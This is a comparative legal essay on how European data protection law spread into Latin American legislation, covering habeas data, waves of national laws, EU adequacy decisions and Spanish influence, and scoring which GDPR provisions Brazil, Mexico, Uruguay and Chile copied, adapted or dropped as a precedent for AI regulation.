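# How European data protection law spread through Latin America and what that predicts for AI rules

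## European data protection law and its arrival in Latin America

Data protection law governs when companies and public bodies may collect information about identifiable people, what they may use it for, how long they may keep it, and what those people can demand of them. The European Union (EU) has had common data protection rules since 1995. Most Latin American countries have since passed general data protection laws, most of which follow the European structure and vocabulary. In 2024 the EU adopted a similarly ambitious law for artificial intelligence (AI), the AI Act, and Latin American legislatures have begun to write AI laws too. How they have handled the European data protection model over a quarter of a century is probably the closest precedent for how they will handle the AI Act.

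Dating the precedent requires care because a legislature may pass a data protection law years before it takes effect, and the authority meant to enforce it may open even later.

### What the European laws require

The EU's first general data protection law was Directive 95/46/EC, adopted in October 1995. A directive requires each member state to achieve a common result through its own laws, so a company in Madrid had to obey a Spanish statute. Under the Directive, organisations needed a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use personal data. They had to collect it for stated purposes, keep it accurate and secure, and hold no more than those purposes required. Stricter rules applied to sensitive data, such as health, religion and political opinion. People could see the data about themselves, have errors corrected or erased, and object to some uses. Each state had to have an independent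 supervisory authority. Data could in principle leave the EU only for countries with adequate protection, which the European Commission can certify in an adequacy decision. The national laws diverged, and *Follow the Leader?* (Carrillo and Jackson, 2022), a comparative study of twenty countries in Central and South America, gives this as one reason the EU replaced the Directive.

The EU replaced the Directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in April 2016 and has applied since May 2018. As a regulation, it binds organisations directly, in the same words throughout the Union. The GDPR keeps the Directive's principles and adds to them. Carrillo and Jackson identify nine "key elements" that show its influence elsewhere. One is its territorial reach, which extends to any organisation in the world that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors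 their behaviour there. The GDPR also places duties on processors, the firms that handle data on another organisation's behalf, as well as on controllers, the organisations that decide what the data is for. Individuals gained an express right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, which grew out of a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice against Google. They also gained a right to data portability, which lets them obtain their data in a machine-readable format and take it to a competitor. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

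The remaining elements cover organisations' internal duties and the penalties for breaking the rules. A controller that suffers a data breach must tell the supervisory authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Before using data in a way that is likely to carry a high risk, the controller must write an impact assessment that describes the planned use, weighs whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out measures against the risks. Public bodies, and organisations whose core business is large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, must appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge and some independence. People harmed by a violation can claim compensation, even for distress without financial loss. Fines for the most serious violations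 run up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failures in duties such as security and breach notification, the maximum is €10 million or 2%.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of uses and puts heavier duties on high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are strictest for the most capable models. Like the GDPR, the Act applies to companies outside Europe that supply the European market.

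### The Brussels effect and the legal transplant

Two concepts from legal scholarship describe how such rules spread. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. It is the EU's ability to regulate global markets without a treaty or the agreement of other states. The de facto Brussels effect works through companies. A firm that sells in Europe must follow European rules there, and if running two versions of a product or policy costs more than running one, it applies the European version everywhere. In *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*, Boshe and Goberna Caride repeat Bradford's examples of Google, Apple, Airbnb, Uber and Netflix, which all changed their global privacy policies to meet EU standards.

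In the de jure Brussels Effect, foreign legislatures adopt rules like the EU's. In Bradford's account, this follows from the behaviour of companies. Exporters that already pay to comply with European rules have reason to press their governments for similar rules at home, so that local competitors have to pay too. Much of the literature now uses the term more loosely, for any foreign law that resembles an EU one, which leaves the cause of the resemblance open. Carrillo and Jackson acknowledge this limit in their own method, which counts key elements in national laws. A match shows correlation, but showing that the GDPR caused it requires studying each country's legislative history.

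"Legal transplant" is an older and more neutral term. The legal historian Alan Watson popularized it in a 1974 book of that name, using it to mean the movement of a rule, or a whole system of law, from one country or people to another. Watson thought that borrowing accounts for most legal change and that rules move easily, even between societies with little in common. Others doubt that it is so easy. Boshe and Goberna Caride cite Peter Blume, who argued that the law can work differently in two countries with the same formal instruments and institutions, because their lawyers and officials think about it differently. They also cite the view of the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, that the GDPR's drafters had the EU in mind and that nobody should expect it to suit every jurisdiction.

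The term "Brussels effect" implies a theory of why a rule spread, whereas a transplant can happen for any reason, including that a drafter found a good text in a neighbouring legal tradition. Some Latin American borrowing from Europe is older than any common EU law on data protection, as Chile shows.

### Habeas data and the ARCO rights

Latin American constitutions gave people rights over files about them before the EU adopted its Directive. They did so through habeas data, a right to see and correct the data that others hold about oneself, with a court action to enforce it. The name imitates habeas corpus, the action against unlawful detention. Boshe and Goberna Caride trace habeas data to the region's experience of military rule, when the armed forces made people disappear. The right to demand state records gave families a legal way to search for missing relatives, and supporters hoped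 it would also help prevent such abuses from happening again.

Accounts differ on which country came first. Boshe and Goberna Caride list Guatemala (1985) and Nicaragua (1987) ahead of Brazil (1988), while Carrillo and Jackson put Brazil first. The disagreement is largely about definition. Guatemala's 1985 constitution lets everyone find out what state records contain about them and have it corrected. Brazil's 1988 constitution created a separate court action under the name habeas data. Colombia followed in 1991 with a right to know, update and rectify information in the databases of public and private bodies. People enforce it through the *tutela*, a fast constitutional action heard by ordinary judges. Paraguay (1992) and Peru (1993) adopted the Brazilian name, and Argentina in 1994 placed habeas data within *amparo*, its general action for protecting fundamental rights. Uruguay's constitution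 has no such clause, and the country introduced habeas data by ordinary statute in 2008. Chile added data protection to its constitution only in 2018.

Lawyers in the region refer to individuals' rights over their data as ARCO, for access, rectification, cancellation and opposition. These are the rights to find out what data an organisation holds about them, to have it corrected, to have it erased (for instance, when the organisation no longer has grounds to keep it), and to demand that the organisation stop using it. The four correspond closely to rights in the 1995 Directive. Mexico put all of them into its constitution in 2009, and most general data protection laws in the region grant at least some of them.

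Habeas data alone offers limited protection. It works after the event, and only for someone who suspects that a file exists and is ready to go to court. It does not require the holder of the data to secure it, report a leak or study the risks in advance, and it creates no regulator. Boshe and Goberna Caride add that a constitutional right of citizens and residents is poorly suited to data that crosses borders, which they see as a reason for the later statutes. But they find habeas data broader than the GDPR in one respect, because people can use it against police and intelligence agencies, whereas Article 23 of the GDPR lets states restrict individual rights. They report that the Constitutional Court of the Dominican Republic ruled against a data protection law because it kept people from exercising their rights over intelligence databases.

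The European model mostly added standing duties for organisations and a public authority to supervise them. Latin America already had most of the individual rights. Boshe and Goberna Caride therefore call it false to attribute the region's data protection law entirely to the Brussels effect.

### Three waves of legislation, 1999 to 2021

Carrillo and Jackson sort the general laws into three waves. The first came after the Directive, with Chile in 1999 and Argentina and Paraguay in 2000, but the three laws had little in common. Chilean legislators took up their bill in 1993, two years before the Directive, and looked to the statutes of Spain, France and England. The law they passed in 1999 created no supervisory authority, did not regulate transfers abroad and provided no effective sanctions, and critics found it insufficient almost immediately. Argentina's Law 25.326 followed the Directive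 closely, and in 2003 the country obtained the region's first adequacy decision. Paraguay's law is a doubtful case, since Boshe and Goberna Caride leave it off their list of comprehensive laws and place Paraguay among the countries still working on a first one in 2022.

A second wave ran from 2008 to 2012. It began with Uruguay's Law 18.331. The drafters modelled it on the Directive, expressly hoping for an adequacy decision, which came in 2012. Mexico passed a law covering only the private sector in 2010. Costa Rica and Peru followed in 2011, and Nicaragua and Colombia in 2012. The Dominican Republic, which is outside the survey's twenty countries, passed its law in 2013. In these years, European ideas regularly reached the region through the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which has linked Latin American authorities with those of Spain and Portugal since 2003. The network published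 a set of model standards in 2017. Bertoni (2020), who headed Argentina's data protection authority when he wrote *Convention 108 and the GDPR*, interprets them as an alignment with the new European rules.

When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, nine of the twenty countries had a general data protection law. Brazil, the largest, did not, though it had created the habeas data action in 1988.

The third wave is the response to the GDPR. Mexico enacted a separate law for public bodies, which took effect in 2017. Uruguay amended its 2008 law through a budget act in October 2018, five months after the GDPR began to apply. A decree filled in the details in 2020. Brazil passed its first general law, the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (LGPD), in August 2018. Panama passed its first in March 2019 and Ecuador in May 2021. According to Carrillo and Jackson, countries without a law tended to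 enact a complete new statute, while several that had one, such as Uruguay, Chile and Colombia, preferred to amend it.

These are dates of enactment, and the laws were applied later. Brazil's law took effect in September 2020, after President Jair Bolsonaro's government had tried to delay it for another year. Sanctions could be imposed only from August 2021, three years after the vote. Panama's law took effect two years after it was adopted.

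Other attempts failed outright. El Salvador's legislature approved a data protection law in April 2021, but President Nayib Bukele vetoed it immediately. In Argentina, a 2018 government bill with nearly all of the GDPR's key elements lapsed in 2020. In Bolivia, neither a 2018 bill nor a similar one in 2019 became law.

Carrillo and Jackson count 18 of the 20 countries as having a general data protection law or trying to enact one at the end of 2021, and 16 as having adopted or debated new standards since 2016. Twelve of the 18 had a law. The other six had proposals at very different stages, and Guyana's was only an announcement by the prime minister and a call for drafts. Of the 16, only six (Brazil, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay) had changed their rules. (The article gives 16 in its conclusion but 12 in its introduction. The country entries support 16 if Guyana's announcement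 counts as debate.) Almost every country had therefore at least considered the European model, but fewer than a third had acted on the GDPR in the five years after its adoption.

Boshe and Goberna Caride cover a wider area, the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean. They list 14 comprehensive laws by 2016 and seven more by 2022, but Colombia is on both lists, so the total should be 20. Their second list includes a 2021 law in Belize, which Carrillo and Jackson describe as having neither a law nor a process to make one. Counting Belize, 13 of the 20 countries in the narrower area had legislated by the end of 2021.

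### The position in December 2026

Chile's reform has taken the longest. President Michelle Bachelet sent Congress a bill to overhaul the 1999 law in March 2017, and it became Law 21.719 in December 2024. The law creates the Personal Data Protection Agency, the supervisory authority Chile had lacked for 25 years, and gives companies and public bodies until 1 December 2026 to prepare. The agency was supposed to be operating by 1 June 2026, but *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reported in August that it had missed this deadline. Associations of large companies were asking for a delay, arguing that they had no legal certainty without an agency.

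The government agreed to seek a postponement. On 1 September it submitted a bill to the Senate that would have moved the start to 1 December 2027, according to Carey's *Government Submits Bill Postponing by One Year the Entry into Force* (2026), a note by a Chilean law firm. The Senate's constitution committee backed the idea unanimously in October. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) describes a bill that leaves the substantive duties unchanged and enlarges the agency's governing council from three members to five. Senators then shortened the delay, moving the new date to October 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). By 18 November Congress had approved the postponement to 15 October 2027, and 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) gives the missing agency as one of the reasons.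 According to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), the text was then ready to become law and included a clause for appointing the council early, which the government hopes will let the agency settle its criteria before the new date. If that date holds, the law will take effect more than ten years after the original bill was introduced.

Mexico moved in another direction in March 2025, when it replaced its data protection laws for companies and public bodies and dissolved the autonomous institute that had supervised them. A federal ministry, the Secretariat of Anti-Corruption and Good Government, took over supervision. Mexico still has general legislation with ARCO rights, but it no longer has the kind of independent authority that European law has required since 1995.

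El Salvador adopted a general data protection law in November 2024, three and a half years after the veto. Guyana had passed one in 2023, and Cuba, which is not among the twenty, had done so in 2022. Paraguay replaced its disputed 2000 law with a comprehensive one in late 2025.

| Country | First general law | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1999 | Law 21.719 of 2024; Congress has voted to move its start to 15 October 2027 |
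| Argentina | 2000 | Government reform bill of 2018 lapsed in 2020 |
| Paraguay | 2000 (disputed) | New comprehensive law, 2025 |
| Uruguay | 2008 | Amendments in 2018, decree in 2020 |
| Mexico | 2010 (private sector) | Public-sector law in force 2017; new laws replaced both in 2025 |
| Costa Rica | 2011 | Decree of 2016 |
| Peru | 2011 | Changes to the implementing decree, 2017 |
| Nicaragua | 2012 | None found by 2021 |
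| Colombia | 2012 | Several general reform bills since 2016, none successful by 2021 |
| Dominican Republic* | 2013 | |
| Brazil | 2018 | In force 2020, sanctions from 2021 |
| Panama | 2019 | In force 2021 |
| Ecuador | 2021 | |
| Belize | 2021 | |
| Cuba* | 2022 | |
| Guyana | 2023 | |
| El Salvador | 2024 | Follows the law vetoed in 2021 |
| Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras, Suriname, Venezuela | No general law known | Bills in all but Venezuela since 2015 |

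*Outside the twenty countries that Carrillo and Jackson surveyed.

On the same basis as the 2021 survey, 15 of the 20 countries now have a general data protection law. Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras, Suriname and Venezuela appear to lack one. With Belize counted correctly, the number has grown by two since the end of 2021. More of the change has been in countries that already had a law, as Chile, Mexico and Paraguay have all rewritten theirs.

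By the end of 2025, neither Argentina nor Costa Rica had enacted its proposed data protection reform, and Argentina was still applying the law it had modelled on the Directive in 2000. In 2021, Carrillo and Jackson had thought that a revised Argentine law close to the GDPR was "merely a question of time" and that Costa Rica's reform bill looked certain to pass.

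## Why Latin American legislators followed the European model

Latin American legislatures could have followed the European model for several reasons, which imply different forecasts for AI. A government that copied data protection law to secure free data flows from Europe has little reason to copy the AI Act, which offers no such benefit. But if it copied the law because Spanish officials and a shared legal tradition had given it a usable text, it may well copy the AI Act too.

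### The rival explanations

Bradford gives a market explanation, in which legislatures follow the interests of companies that export to the EU. Boshe and Goberna Caride cite a stronger version from Christopher Kuner, a scholar of data protection law, who holds that other countries have little choice but to adopt the European framework if they want to keep up data flows and trade.

Paul Schwartz, an American law professor, objected in 2019 that the market only partly explains the spread of EU data protection law. As Carrillo and Jackson report his argument, the EU also spreads its law through negotiation and other deliberate strategies, and it had a "highly transplantable legal model" whose concepts competed well with other ideas. On this view, a country may borrow the text because it is good and ready to use, regardless of how much it trades with Europe.

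Graham Greenleaf, who tracks data privacy laws worldwide, counted 145 countries with such laws in 2021 and found that both the GDPR and Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, had strongly influenced them. These countries' economies differ so much that trade with the EU is unlikely to be the whole cause. However, similarities between the laws don't show why countries adopted them. Lee Bygrave, another data privacy scholar, describes a less deliberate process called regulatory acculturation, in which a state adopts a norm without much thought about its merits because it wants to belong to a group or look legitimate.

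Writers on Latin America also credit the work of Spanish officials and the region's own constitutional rights. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Market access | Countries that trade heavily with the EU legislate first and apply for adequacy, and exporters lobby for the law |
| Expert networks and Spanish promotion | Bills follow Spanish statutes, and contact with Spanish officials comes before the bill |
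| Treaty and club membership | Laws pass shortly before accession and contain what the club requires |
| Fit with constitutional rights | Countries with a habeas data right legislate earlier, and refuse European rules that clash with their own rights |
| A ready-made text | Countries borrow without a commercial reason and favour the best-known provisions |

The most direct evidence on motive comes from interviews reported in *The influence of European Union personal data protection standards in Latin America* (Veronese, Silveira and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of them at the universities of Brasília and Minho, asked people in nine countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay) whether EU law had shaped their national rules and, if so, how. They interviewed government officials, staff of data protection authorities, business people,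 academics and civil society groups so that no one sector's view would dominate. They also interviewed people in Spain and Portugal.

The study provides limited evidence about causes. The article does not give the total number of interviews or how many people held each view. The researchers chose only countries that already had a law, so nobody from Guatemala or Bolivia could explain why European influence had not produced one there. The researchers also brought up the EU themselves, which may have encouraged interviewees to credit it.

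### How an adequacy decision works

An adequacy decision is the clearest reward the EU offers for a European-style data protection law. Without one, a European company sending personal data abroad normally needs another legal safeguard, such as clauses in its contract with the recipient. Transfers to Brazil normally needed such safeguards until January 2026, and MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* describes them as a source of complexity.

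The Commission first studies the country's law and practice, including the rules for organisations that receive data and how far public authorities can access it. The country must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a standard that the EU's Court of Justice clarified in its 2015 *Schrems* judgment. The European Commission's decision on Brazil, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), explains that a country does not have to replicate EU rules point by point and may use different means if they work in practice. The Commission judges the system as a whole, including supervision and enforcement, so in principle a country that faithfully copied the GDPR could still fail if nobody enforced the law.

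If the Commission is satisfied, four formal steps follow, according to *Draft UK adequacy decisions* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. The Commission proposes a decision, the EDPB gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states must approve the draft before the Commission adopts it. The European Parliament also has a right of scrutiny, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission starts process to maintain free and safe data flows*.

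Once an adequacy decision is in force, organisations in the EU can send personal data to the country it covers without further authorisation. But a Brazilian company that serves customers in the EU must still obey the GDPR directly, because the decision does not change the law's territorial reach. Adequacy therefore does little for exporters that already deal with European consumers. It mostly benefits businesses that receive data from European organisations, such as call centres and data centres, and the European organisations that hire them. This is a narrower group than the exporters Bradford describes.

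### Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil

Argentina obtained its EU adequacy decision in 2003. A civil society representative from the country told Veronese and colleagues that European investors, especially telecommunications companies, had reportedly made a data protection law a condition of investing there. A government interviewee gave the same account and added that the drafters drew on the Spanish legislation of the time and talked directly with the Spanish Data Protection Agency.

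Argentina has since kept its adequacy status without a new statute. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPB recommendations on European Commission review of the adequacy of safeguards*, an entry on the Board's letter of December 2024, records that the Commission reviewed the eleven adequacy decisions it had made under the 1995 Directive and found that Argentina and Uruguay still gave adequate protection. Argentina had by then joined Convention 108, but its 2018 reform bill had lapsed. Carrillo and Jackson report that the wish to keep adequacy had helped to inspire reform in both countries, though in Argentina it was not enough to get the bill passed.

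Uruguay fits the market explanation best, because the drafters of its 2008 law had adequacy in mind from the start. The national authority then worked to bring the legislation up to the Commission's standard. Interviewees associated the 2012 adequacy decision with easier foreign investment and the chance to host data centres and call centres. The decision also seems to have kept Uruguay close to later European decisions. When the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for data transfers to the United States, Uruguay took the same position within months. But Spain was involved in Uruguay too. Its agency sent missions of experts, and Uruguayan legislators amended the law several times.

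Brazil's adequacy decision is the region's third, by the count in *What Brazil's Adequacy Status Will Mean For EU Data Flow* (Baladi, Lukic and Hubert, 2026), and the first under the GDPR. The European Commission opened the formal procedure on 5 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and Brazil National Data Protection Authority adopted mutual adequacy decisions*, and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) dates Brazil's matching decision on the EU to the following day, which probably explains why some reports give 27 January for both. The two decisions cover the public and private sectors, the widest scope the legislation allows, according to the European Commission's *Joint press statement* (2026). The Commission must carry out its first review within four years and can suspend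 or repeal its decision.

Brazil's motives in 2018 are less clear. The adequacy decision came more than seven years after the vote on the LGPD. Brazil created its data protection authority by a law of 2019, made it independent in 2022 and upgraded its status again in September 2025, the same month the formal adequacy procedure began. A government preparing for an adequacy assessment might act in this order, but so might one slowly building a regulator for its own reasons. The official explanations do not settle the matter either. The joint statement stresses human rights, research and regulatory cooperation, whereas Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* presents the decision as part of a wider trade partnership between the EU and Latin American countries.

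### How much the market explains

Carrillo and Jackson ranked market forces last among the causes they considered. As far as they knew in 2021, no Latin American country besides Argentina and Uruguay had applied for an EU adequacy decision. European countries were also rarely among the main trading partners of the region's largest economies. In the 2018 figures they cite, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico traded mainly with China, the United States and their own neighbours, although Germany was among the top five sources of imports for all three and the Netherlands was one of Brazil's main export markets. Legislators and commentators mostly justified European rules as the most modern and protective available.

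Each of these points is weaker than it looks. Brazil has since obtained adequacy, and Carrillo and Jackson themselves noted that Brazil and Mexico were considering it. The trade figures list EU members separately, but the EU is a single market with one data protection law, so the relevant figure is the total for all members, which is larger than Germany's or the Netherlands' alone. The figures also leave out investment, the factor that mattered in the Argentine account. Legislators' public reasons are only a partial guide to their motives, because a bill is easier to defend as a protection of rights than as a way to help call centres.

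Even so, the market explanation does not account for most of the region. Of the 15 surveyed countries that now have a general law, only three have an adequacy decision. Peru, Colombia, Costa Rica, Panama and Ecuador all passed broadly European laws without one. Bradford's mechanism also requires companies to press for the law at home, and none of the interviewees quoted by Veronese and colleagues describes local exporters doing so. Some of the evidence suggests business opposition instead. A Peruvian interviewee from the business sector called the European standard overprotective, and one from civil society there said that the power of private companies had made stronger regulation difficult.

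The limited influence of the United States is also hard to explain on purely commercial grounds. One Peruvian business interviewee put American influence in politics and the economy at a hundred times Europe's, but called its influence on data protection nil. Others in the study agreed on the direction, though the figures are only one person's impression. Colombia and Chile were partial exceptions. Colombia's data protection regulator is the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which also handles competition and consumer protection, much as the US Federal Trade Commission does. But on the law's content, the explanatory statement to the 2012 statute refers to the EU and not to the United States.

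### Spain and the Ibero-American Network

People usually described Spain's role when explaining how European rules had reached their country. Veronese and colleagues conclude that the Spanish Data Protection Agency was a primary influence, along with the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which they see as largely reflecting the agency's views. The network is a forum for public and private bodies, and one of its purposes is to promote legislation. A Peruvian interviewee from the business sector called it the main lobby for data protection laws in the region.

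The texts of the laws partly support this. Interviewees in Costa Rica, Peru and Mexico recognised Spain's former data protection law in their own. A Colombian academic traced the country's 2012 law to an even older Spanish statute, passed in 1992, three years before the EU adopted its Directive. Part of the apparent Brussels effect in Colombia may therefore have originated in Spain. According to a business interviewee, the Spanish agency and the network first put data protection on Mexico's agenda and helped persuade the country to give responsibility for it to the institute that already handled access to public information.

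The network's 2017 standards were an attempt to do this systematically. Boshe and Goberna Caride describe the standards' purpose as harmonising the region's legislation. A Spanish interviewee in the Brasília and Minho study said they were meant as a reference for countries beginning to legislate. The people promoting the model also used a market argument for it, as when the same interviewee called having countries aligned with Europe a commercial and economic advance.

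Governments watched their neighbours as well as Spain. Veronese and colleagues found that a country was more likely to align with Europe when its neighbours were doing so. An official of Panama's authority, for instance, regarded the country's European-style law as an advantage over its neighbours.

Interviews about events ten or twenty years ago need checking against the legislative record. The same article describes Chile's 1999 law as based on the 1995 Directive, but Chilean legislators had taken up the bill in 1993. People who now think of data protection as European may remember the European influence as earlier or more direct than it was.

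### Convention 108 and the OECD

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU but including all 27 EU members. It opened Convention 108 for signature in January 1981, and countries outside Europe can join if their laws meet its standards. In 2018 it agreed an updated version, Convention 108+. Uruguay became the first country outside Europe to join the original treaty in 2013, and Argentina and Mexico followed after 2016. In 2023, Veronese and colleagues counted no other parties among the nine countries they studied, and only Uruguay as a party to the updated version.

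The treaty probably did not prompt the first laws, since Argentina, Uruguay and Mexico had legislated in 2000, 2008 and 2010, well before they joined. It is more likely to have prompted later reforms. An Argentine academic told the researchers that the desire to join gave countries a strong impulse to change their rules, and named Costa Rica and Ecuador as examples. But by the end of 2025, Costa Rica had still not enacted its reform bill, which would have met the treaty's requirements. In Mexico, an interviewee said that the original treaty had been easier to comply with than Convention 108+, and that the political will for the newer version was lacking.

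Governments join Convention 108 for practical reasons as well as for prestige. Argentina's data protection authority uses the treaty to get help from foreign counterparts in investigations it could not carry out alone. An official at Brazil's authority described accession more as "the recognition of a status", which is close to Bygrave's idea of acculturation. Membership is also linked to adequacy. In its assessment of Brazil, the European Commission noted that the country was an observer on the convention's committee.

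The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly high-income democracies, has had privacy guidelines since 1980. Chile is the main example of the OECD's influence. According to Carrillo and Jackson, the government presented its reform bill with the OECD's framework as the primary reference and did not mention the GDPR in the introduction. But the bill included the right to data portability, one of the GDPR's best-known innovations, and an official of Chile's transparency council called the GDPR "the guiding principle" of the reform in an interview. Chile seems to have used the OECD's framework to justify a bill that took much of its text from EU law.

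### Constitutional rights and the problem of fit

Carrillo and Jackson's first explanation is that European law suited countries whose constitutions already treated privacy and access to one's own data as fundamental rights. Their second, which is close to Schwartz's, is that legislators regarded the European rules as the best formulation available and could choose the parts they wanted.

The countries that Carrillo and Jackson studied in detail all accepted a right to have data erased, but none expressly adopted the wider European right to be forgotten. Critics in the region saw the wider right as a tool of censorship. The Organization of American States' Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression also rejected it, at a time when societies in the region were still seeking the truth about past dictatorships. This refusal is some evidence for the constitutional explanation, because countries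 that only wanted to please the EU would have had less reason to reject the wider right.

However, a constitutional habeas data clause is a poor predictor of whether a country will pass a data protection law. Uruguay has no such clause but became one of Europe's closest followers. Guatemala has had a constitutional right over state records since 1985 and still appears to have no general data protection law.

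Boshe and Goberna Caride question whether following Europe was wise. They argue that a law which ignores local culture will not solve local problems, and they want regions to develop rules together rather than take them from one "super legislator". But much of their evidence of a clash in values comes from Africa, where the regional human rights charter contains no right to privacy. They also note that Latin America, like the EU, recognises data protection as a fundamental right in itself.

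Their criticism is more convincing for Latin America when it concerns economies and institutions. The Peruvian business interviewee who found the standard overprotective also argued that such rules create a huge compliance gap in an economy with many informal businesses. Another Peruvian interviewee, from civil society, said that the country had imported its 2011 law before people knew what data protection was, and that the law was never applied. The last claim is too sweeping, because Peru's authority does apply the law. But copying does have a drawback, because legislators can adopt a text much faster than a country can acquire the regulators, lawyers and informed public the text depends on.

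### What the evidence can separate

Comparing countries rules out some simple explanations. Most countries passed a European-style law without an EU adequacy decision, so adequacy was not necessary. Uruguay passed such a law without a habeas data clause, and Guatemala has not passed one despite having a constitutional right over personal data. The three countries that had joined Convention 108 by 2023 did so after passing their first laws, so joining cannot explain those laws. Commercial dependence on the United States did not lead countries to adopt American rules.

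Spanish promotion is much harder to separate from the appeal of the text. Most of the region shares Spain's language and legal tradition, so a Spanish statute was both what Spanish officials recommended and what drafters could most easily use. Brazil offers a partial test. It uses Portuguese and had no data protection authority until after it passed the LGPD, so contact between authorities can hardly have been the main route for European influence on the 2018 law. The law still closely resembles the GDPR, which favours Schwartz's explanation. The test is only partial because Portugal also belongs to the Ibero-American network, and Brazilian academics and officials had other contacts with Europe.

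In Uruguay, by contrast, it is hard to tell which influence led legislators to follow the European model. Within a few years, the country had a text based on the EU Data Protection Directive, visits from Spanish experts and the hope of an EU adequacy decision, and any one of these might have been enough.

The evidence shows more clearly where the text of these laws came from than why each government decided to legislate. Countries with very different economic interests drew mainly on European law, often in the form Spain had given it. Their motives varied more. Argentina sought investment, Uruguay sought EU recognition that its data protection was adequate, and Chile was concerned with its standing as an OECD member. The motives in Peru and Colombia remain largely unknown. Establishing them would require drafting files and lobbying records from the years before each vote, because comparing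 statutes or interviewing people a decade later cannot replace those records.

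## Which GDPR provisions were copied, adapted or dropped

Carrillo and Jackson made the most systematic record of how much of the GDPR legislators kept, checking four countries' rules against their nine elements of the regulation. For Brazil they used the 2018 LGPD, and for Uruguay the 2008 law with its 2018 amendments and 2020 decree. For Mexico they chose the 2017 law on public bodies because the law on companies predated the GDPR. Chile had only a bill in 2021, so they examined that.

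A GDPR duty counts as copied if a legislature enacts it with the same function and strength, adapted if the legislature changes its strength or form, and dropped if the legislature leaves it out.

### How the scoring works

Carrillo and Jackson turned each element into a question, such as whether the law requires controllers to report data breaches. Territorial reach produced two questions, one about organisations abroad and one about processors, so each country has ten answers. They gave full credit to a provision that served the same function as its European counterpart, even if the legislature had reworded it or left out details, and could give partial credit for an incomplete match. Chile's bill, for example, got a "yes" for breach notice although it set no deadline. A "yes" can therefore mean that the country copied the duty or adapted it.

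Two of the questions only partly measure the GDPR element they are meant to cover. The GDPR gives people compensation even for distress, but the question on liability covers only whether processors are liable for breaking the law. The question on penalties is whether the country introduced heavier ones. Mexico therefore gets a "yes" for new fines on officials of less than 7,000 US dollars, while Uruguay gets a "no" because it did not change its 2008 fines, although they go up to about 57,000 dollars.

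The table gives the study's scores, with an added column for the law that Chile enacted in 2024.

| Element | Brazil | Mexico (public bodies) | Uruguay | Chile, 2021 bill | Chile, Law 21.719 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond the country's borders | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | No | Yes | Copied |
| Duties on processors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copied, though the duties vary |
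| Right to be forgotten | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Dropped, with ordinary erasure kept |
| Data portability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Copied, except in Uruguay |
| Withdrawing consent as easily as giving it | No | No | Unlikely | Substantially | Substantially | Mostly dropped |
| Breach notice | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adapted |
| Impact assessments | No, only on request | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Copied or adapted |
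| Data protection officer | Partly | Partly | Yes | No, optional | No, optional | Adapted |
| Liability of processors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| Heavier penalties | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Adapted |

The number of full matches in the 2021 comparison is a poor measure of how closely a law resembles the GDPR. Brazil has the fewest, four out of ten, yet Carrillo and Jackson write that it "checks nearly every box" and describe the LGPD as following the GDPR's format, logic and structure. Mexico, Uruguay and the Chilean bill have six each, although the Chilean bill's introduction never mentioned the GDPR.

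Some individual scores are also debatable. Brazil gets partial credit for breach notice because companies need to report only breaches that may cause risk or harm, but the GDPR also exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk. Brazil gets a "no" on consent, although its law gives people a free and simple procedure for withdrawing it. The Chilean bill passed with a clause allowing people to withdraw consent by "similar or equivalent means", which is closer to the European rule but not the same.

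### Changes since 2021

Chile's final law is closer to the GDPR than the bill was. Article 1 bis of *Ley núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024) covers organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in Chile, even free of charge, or that monitor their behaviour. This is nearly the same test as the GDPR's, whereas the bill kept the narrower scope of the 1999 law. The final law also makes impact assessments compulsory, which the bill did not. These two changes bring Chile to eight matches out of ten, more than any of the four scored in 2021.

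Legislators could draw on more than six years of experience with the GDPR before the final vote, which may explain the change. The government also became more open about the European model. ANCI's *Los avances que traerá la nueva ley de protección de datos personales* (2025), a leaflet from Chile's cybersecurity agency, lists alignment with EU rules among the law's main effects.

Mexico's 2025 law on public bodies keeps portability and impact assessments. The new law on companies stays close to the 2010 law and still has no right to portability or compulsory impact assessment. Companies must report serious breaches to the people affected but not to the regulator. Three of Mexico's six full matches in the table therefore apply only to public bodies.

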